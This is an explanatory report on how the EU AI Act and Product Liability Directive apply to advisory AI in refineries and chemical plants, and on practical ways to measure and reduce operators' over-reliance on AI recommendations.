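Most advisory software in refineries and chemical plants probably falls outside the EU's high-risk category for AI systems. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that a system can qualify through a list of uses or through EU product law.

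According to the European Commission, the list of high-risk uses covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not include refineries, chemical plants or oil pipelines. A leak-detection model could therefore be high-risk on a gas pipeline but not on a crude oil line like Enbridge's.

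Through product law, a system is high-risk if it is a covered product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. Alston & Bird, a law firm, lists pressure equipment among the covered products. AI that a manufacturer builds into a pressure vessel to keep it from bursting could therefore be high-risk, even at a refinery. Software that forecasts upsets across a whole unit is harder to fit into this category, because a refinery is not a product under these laws.

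| System | Probably high-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leak-detection model that protects people near a gas supply line | Yes | Gas supply is on the list and the purpose is safety |
| The same model on a crude oil pipeline | No | Oil supply is not on the list |
| Overfill warning for a whole tank farm at a chemical plant | No | Chemical plants are not on the list |
| AI safety device built into a pressure vessel that needs outside assessment | Yes | Product law covers the vessel |
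| Software that only saves fuel at a power station | No | It has no safety function |

These answers depend on the meaning of "safety component", which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) redefined in July. A component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software solely for the non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

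A supplier has some reason to describe a model as an operator aid that improves efficiency, but this strategy is limited because the test is what happens when the model fails. Suppose a power station stops sending people to inspect a boiler because a model now monitors it. If the model misses a fault, people could get hurt, even if the supplier described it as a way to improve efficiency.

It is less clear whether an alarm that only informs the operator can be a safety component. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) date from May, before the legislators adopted the new definition. The law firm Cuatrecasas says that under this draft an infrastructure system must directly protect physical integrity, and that merely informative functions do not count. Yet the Act's introduction gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a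 safety component. The most sensible reading is that a monitor can qualify if its purpose is to warn of danger, even when a person has to act on the warning. A display of yesterday's average pressure would be merely informative.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list of uses from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for an assessment. Software that sorts incident reports into folders might qualify. But Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation can't count as preparatory. A system that advises isolating a leaking gas main would therefore not be exempt as preparation, even if an operator has to approve the advice.

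Where the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply, a chemical plant still has to follow workplace-safety law and EU rules on major accidents. Those laws require the company to control the hazard whether or not it uses AI.

### Which dates now apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for products. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. As of December 2026, no control room has to meet the high-risk oversight duties.

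Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules even after the rules take effect. If a supplier lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new obligations, unless the design changes significantly. An agent launched in 2026 could therefore still be exempt when a gas network buys it in 2029. Suppliers update AI software often, so the meaning of "significant" will matter a great deal.

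The amendments treat machinery, including many compressors and pumps, separately. The Commission must write requirements for high-risk AI into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must carry over the AI Act's design requirements, which include human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. Article 26 is not among the provisions to carry over. A maker may therefore have to design a compressor's AI for human oversight, while the AI Act may not require the plant to appoint a competent overseer with the authority to act.

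One duty already applies to refineries and chemical plants that use AI. Under the amended Article 4, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the staff's training and experience and where they use the system. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

### When someone claims compensation

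The AI Act mainly sets rules for making and using AI. Compensation for a person injured in an explosion can fall under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which was adopted in 2024 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules.

An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Because AI can make the defect and its link to the damage hard to prove, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume a defect or a causal link. A plant that develops a model for its own use can count as the manufacturer.

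Suppose advisory software wrongly recommends that an operator keep filling a tank, the operator accepts the advice, and the tank overflows, causing a fire that burns a neighbour's house. The supplier can't avoid the neighbour's claim by stating in its contract that the software is only advisory. To decide whether the product was defective, a court would consider its instructions and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. If the supplier could foresee that busy operators would follow the advice without checking it, calling the software advisory would be a weak defence.

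Under the Directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the injured person's compensation, so a liable supplier would owe the neighbour the same amount despite the operator's mistake. The supplier might then try to recover some of the money from the plant, and the acknowledgement could become evidence in that dispute. If the operator were injured, the supplier could also use the acknowledgement against the operator's claim, because a court can reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was partly at fault.

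The refinery cannot claim compensation under the Directive for its wrecked equipment or lost production. Only individuals can claim for their own losses, and they cannot claim for damage to property they use exclusively for professional purposes. The refinery would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, its insurance or other national law. A clause stating that the operator makes every decision could matter a great deal between the refinery and the supplier, even though it offers no defence against the neighbour.

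## How can a plant keep the decision with the operator and check it?

A contract stating that the operator makes every decision doesn't show that this happens in practice. To check, a plant has to count its operators' responses to right advice separately from their responses to wrong advice.

### Two rates instead of one

Let R be the share of right recommendations that an operator follows, W the share of wrong ones, and q the share of all recommendations that are right. The overall acceptance rate is then:

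acceptance = qR + (1 − q)W

Suppose the software gives 1,000 recommendations and 900 are right.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (R) | 855 of 900 (95%) | 855 of 900 (95%) |
| Follows wrong advice (W) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Accepts overall | 94.5% | 87.5% |
| Errors caught | 10 | 80 |
| Rejections that were justified | 10 of 55 (18%) | 80 of 125 (64%) |

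The acceptance rates are only seven points apart, although B catches eight times as many errors. A third operator who rejected one recommendation in eight at random would also accept 87.5%, and would catch only 12 or 13 errors. Better software makes the acceptance rate even less useful. If 99% of the advice were right, A would accept just under 95% and B just over 94%.

W is not enough by itself, because an operator who rejects everything gets a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of AI users must measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which doesn't show whether they were right to agree. Trust ratings don't show this either, since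 people may trust a system simply because it shares their opinion.

R is fairly easy to estimate because most advice is right, but W is harder because wrong advice is rare and isn't marked as wrong when it appears on the screen.

### Drills with wrong advice

The most direct way to estimate W is to deliberately give operators wrong advice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* and compare it to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. They define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. A drill therefore needs a fault that operators usually diagnose correctly without help, because otherwise a failure may only show that the fault was hard.

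Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) ran a similar drill, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In it, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system, 42 of them with software that diagnosed its faults. The software gave 18 correct diagnoses, then a wrong one. Of the 42 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had told everyone to check the diagnoses. Only one of the 14 students without the software misdiagnosed the same fault.

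A plant needs many drills to measure one operator. An operator who follows 45% of wrong advice would still catch five errors out of five about one time in twenty. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, as in the example above, a test with five errors has 50 recommendations, which at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours in the simulator. Pooling results is more practical. If twenty operators each meet five wrong recommendations over a year of regular training, the plant can estimate its W to within roughly ten percentage points, which is enough to tell 20% from 90%.

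Hunter and colleagues prefer unannounced drills during normal work because they are more realistic, except where a mistake could do serious harm before someone stops it. They name time pressure, irreversible decisions and a lack of fail-safes as warning signs. A control room can have all three, so drills that give operators wrong advice belong on a training simulator, never on the live console. Simulator drills are less realistic because operators expect trouble, so the W that a plant measures there is probably lower than the real one.

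Drills also change behaviour. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 44 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and another at the end. Two of them followed the second one, compared with nine of another 44 students who had seen only right diagnoses until then. The effect seems to be specific to the type of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some students practise with software that failed to report two faults. In the later test, 18% of them overlooked the first unreported fault, compared with 80% of the other students. But both groups followed a wrong diagnosis about equally often (74% overall). A plant that wants to prepare operators for both unreported faults and wrong advice has to include both in its drills.

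It is unknown how long the benefit lasts, since these students worked with the software for only hours. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. That is consistent with the behavior of the students who ignored a plain warning to check. Experiencing a failure seems to work better than hearing about one, but it does not eliminate the bias.

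Drills can also make operators reject too much right advice. Suppose that after a drill, Operator A's acceptance of wrong advice (W) falls from 90% to 60%, but acceptance of right advice (R) falls from 95% to 70%. If every rejection of right advice leads to a mistake and every rejection of wrong advice leads to the right action, A's share of correct decisions drops from 86.5% to 67%. A drill should therefore include right advice too. Hunter and colleagues also recommend debriefing operators after each drill and watching morale, because people who constantly expect a trick may become anxious or turn to software that the company doesn't monitor.

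### What real events and response times can add

A plant can also have engineers review real recommendations and judge which were right. Rejected advice is the best place to start, because there is little of it and it is informative. In the table, 18% of A's rejections were justified, compared with 64% of B's, so reviewing even 50 rejections would be enough to distinguish the two. To calculate W, the reviewers also need a random sample of accepted advice. If they look only at cases that ended badly, they will miss the wrong recommendations that did no harm.

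Reviewers should judge each case using only the information available at the time, without knowing what the operator did. They still cannot settle some cases, because the operator's action may have prevented the event the software forecast. Reviews also measure W only for errors that occurred, which may not include the most dangerous ones.

Response times are easy to collect. Amazu and colleagues point out that plants already log operators' interventions but rarely analyse them. If checking a recommendation takes five minutes and the operator accepts it in eight seconds, the operator didn't check it after it appeared, but may have already diagnosed the fault. A slow acceptance is equally ambiguous because the operator may have spent the time on something else.

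Even a year of response times recorded while the advice is good might not identify the operators who will miss bad advice. In the first life-support experiment, each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so Manzey and colleagues could measure how long students spent on each one. While the software was right, the students who would later catch its wrong diagnosis took about as long as those who would follow it. The first group slowed down only when the readings contradicted the software.

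The number of readings people opened was a more promising measure in one study, but much less so in the other. Bahner and colleagues listed the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and calculated the share that each student opened. On the earlier faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89%, and those who followed it had opened 49%. But in the study by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 people who went wrong had opened every reading they needed. On a real console, many trends are also always on the screen, so the log doesn't show whether an operator looked at them.

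So response times and clicks are useful for choosing which cases to review. They can't replace the drills.

### Separate buttons for seen, agreed and acted

An ordinary acknowledgement records at most that somebody saw the alarm. A model alarm could have three separate entries. "Seen" would stop the flashing. "Agreed" would record the operator's verdict on the diagnosis, with "disagree" and "not sure" as the other options. The system should fill in "acted" from the command log wherever possible, because a button would record only that the operator claimed to have acted. The operator would enter radio calls by hand.

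With these entries, the engineer who clicked on the compressor alert at 03:04 would have marked it as seen. The console operator, opening it three minutes later, would have found that nobody had agreed with it or acted on it.

No trial of such buttons in a control room appears to have been published, so the case for them rests on the information they would add to the log. They would also add work when operators have the least time. In the seven minutes before the Toledo operator's radio call, two more entries per alarm would have meant 110 more keystrokes, so it makes sense to reserve the buttons for model alarms that come with a recommendation. Even then, operators could come to press "agreed" as automatically as they acknowledge alarms, and a plant would find this out only through drills.

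### Diagnosing the fault before seeing the advice

The software can show an alarm and the measurements behind it but withhold its diagnosis until the operator has chosen a likely cause. Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick acceptance of the diagnosis.

Logging the operator's first judgement improves measurement. W counts every wrong recommendation that an operator follows, including those where the operator would have made the same mistake alone. With a first judgement in the log, the plant can separate these cases. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures for this. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, out of those where they were right at first and the advice was wrong. If there were 40 such cases and the operator kept the right answer in 30, the score is 75%. Relative AI reliance is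 the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those where they were wrong at first and the advice was right.

The evidence that deciding first improves decisions is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier work in which forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. It also cites a study in which three such measures failed when 373 people judged the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of online shopping, AI summaries had the most influence on people who read them before the customer reviews. People who read them afterwards often didn't change their opinion. Seeing the advice last therefore protects against bad advice, but it may also stop good advice from having any effect.

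Making a first judgement before seeing the software's advice can also lead to errors. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people write answers with the help of a language model. Some who had already written a correct answer added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. An operator might similarly carry out both their own response and the software's. If the operator's first guess is wrong and the software makes the same mistake, the operator may become surer of it. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes this "false confirmation" among pathologists.

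Requiring a diagnosis before showing the advice also takes time and can annoy operators. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the measures that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find frustrating. In the heater example, a one-minute diagnosis would use a third of the operator's three spare minutes. A plant could limit the step to slow-moving problems and drills, and release the advice automatically after a set time. The step should be turned off during an alarm flood.

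### Showing the trends, or explaining the advice

Accepting advice without checking it can be perfectly rational for the person doing it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets this out formally. Let P(AI) and P(H) be the chances that the software and the unaided person are right, λ the cost of the person's effort, and s what it is worth to that person to be right instead of wrong. The person will accept the advice if:

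P(AI) > P(H) − λ/s

If the software is right 90% of the time and an operator who investigates is right 95% of the time, the operator will still accept the advice whenever the effort of investigating outweighs the benefit of being right 5 percentage points more often. A plant can't do much to improve its operators' skill during a shift, but it can make checking easier.

Raw trends are a good candidate for checking the advice, because operators know how to read them. Ziadeh and Knoche found that experts in a field depend less on explanations of individual recommendations, since they can often decide from the data. The trends have to include a measurement the model did not use. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and against their own sight, hearing and touch. For the heater recommendation, the panel could show the reading from a second pressure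 transmitter next to the forecast. For every alarm, an engineer has to choose an extra reading that would look different if the advice were wrong.

Showing people a trend does not ensure that they take it in. In the second life-support experiment, five students followed the wrong diagnosis after opening every reading they needed, and four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. Asking the operator to type in the independent reading might help, though these experiments did not test it.

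Written explanations have a weaker record. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI assessed each car from its photographs and specifications. Each person saw a written explanation, the AI's separate verdicts from the two sources, both, or neither.

| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
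|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Without separate verdicts | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made people follow correct advice more often but had no measurable effect on how well they caught the AI's errors. Separate verdicts made people worse at catching those errors, but the share of correct decisions rose by about two percentage points because the AI was right more often than not. A plant that measured only correct decisions would count separate verdicts as an improvement.

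The harm came from cases where the two verdicts agreed. In those cases, showing the verdicts reduced the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, although Mishra and colleagues had designed the study so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. Both verdicts came from the same model, so their agreement was no more independent than agreement among several trends fed by one transmitter. Operators may do better than the car buyers, who were amateurs and never learned which answers were right, but the result is a good reason to test a panel before trusting it.

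An explanation is most useful when it gives the operator something quick to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. "Steam pressure will fall because boiler 2 has lost its feed pump" meets that condition because the operator can look at the pump. A bar chart of how much each sensor contributed to the prediction usually doesn't make checking that easy. Likelihood displays, which show how sure the model is, have also had mixed results.

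### A reason for every answer, and an owner for every alarm

Many systems ask for a reason only when an operator rejects advice, so rejecting takes more effort than accepting. Extra effort of this kind discouraged corrections in the annotation experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Requiring a reason for accepting advice as well removes that difference. At 20 seconds per reason, twenty recommendations a shift would take the operator about seven minutes.

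The reasons will be worthless if operators learn to pick the first one on the list. Operators could use a short list to record what they checked: a second instrument, a report from the field, or nothing. They must be able to choose "nothing" without being punished, or nobody will choose it and the plant will lose its best warning that operators don't have time to check. A standard holding action, such as reducing the load while someone investigates, would also give an operator who rejects the advice something safe to do.

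Naming an owner and a response for each model alarm does the most to prevent what happened with the compressor. This extends ordinary alarm rationalisation to the model's output, and the evidence for it comes mostly from accidents in which nobody had been assigned that responsibility. CISA likewise asks for written procedures that cover AI-related operations, so that people know their roles. Reviewing a model alarm takes more work than reviewing a fixed limit because an anomaly score can have dozens of causes, and the team may only be able to write "compare these three readings, then call the process engineer".

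### Working without the model

Operators who always have the model may lose the ability to manage without it, a risk that CISA's guidance also raises. The life-support experiment showed a small sign of this within two hours. Once the software was no longer available, students who had carried out its recommendations by hand were better at keeping the system stable than they had been at the start, while students whose software had carried out the recommendations itself were slightly worse. Diagnosis did not get worse in any group.

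A plant can schedule periods in which the model runs but operators don't see its output. Operators then keep using their own skills, and the plant can measure how often they are right without the model, which is P(H) in the formula above. Because operators don't have the model's help during these periods, an engineer should watch the hidden output and step in if it forecasts something serious.

Periods without the model prepare a crew for an outage but not for bad advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, people working on a process-control simulation lost much more accuracy when the software was wrong than when it was unavailable. A plant that does well on its days without the model may still have a W of 90%.

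### One model alarm, from design review to closure

Suppose the refinery with the failing compressor bearing had reviewed its model's output and classed it as an alarm, and the bearing then failed in the same way. A complete record could look like this:

| When | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Design review, March** | |
| Condition | Bearing warming fast, with a trip forecast within 45 minutes |
| Likely causes | Worn bearing, poor oil supply, faulty sensor |
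| Consequence | Compressor trips and production stops |
| Owner | Console operator; shift supervisor if the operator has not accepted within 5 minutes |
| Response | Check, then start the standby at least 25 minutes before the forecast trip |
| Independent check | Second bearing sensor, which the model does not use |
| Trial | Six months hidden from operators: 11 alarms, 6 of them true, 1 fault missed |
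| **Event, October** | |
| 03:00 | Software raises the alarm under its own identity and saves the model version and inputs |
| 03:01 | Seen and accepted, with the operator's name |
| 03:03 | Operator's diagnosis: bearing or oil supply |
| 03:03 | Software shows its advice: worn bearing, start the standby |
| 03:07 | Agreed. Reason: second sensor at 88°C and rising |
| 03:08 | Acted: start command, copied from the command log |
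| 03:20 | Ordinary alarm at 95°C, linked to this record |
| 03:36 | Standby takes the load; operator stops the compressor |
| 03:50 | Model alarm clears; record stays open |
| **Closure** | |
| 06:00 | Next operator accepts the handover: no standby available |
| Next day | Engineer inspects the bearing and finds it worn. Alarm true, diagnosis right, action right |
| Four days later | Engineer confirms the repair and closes the record |

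The operator makes four short entries during the event, and the software can fill in most of the rest. The sequence leaves seven minutes to spare before the 03:15 deadline for starting the standby.

The record has separate verdicts on the diagnosis and the action because one can be right when the other is wrong. If the engineer had found a sound bearing and a blocked oil filter, the diagnosis would have been wrong, but starting the standby would still have been right. Staff need the inspection to judge both. If they closed the record when the alarm cleared at 03:50, they would know that the operator had followed the advice, but not whether to count that towards R or W.
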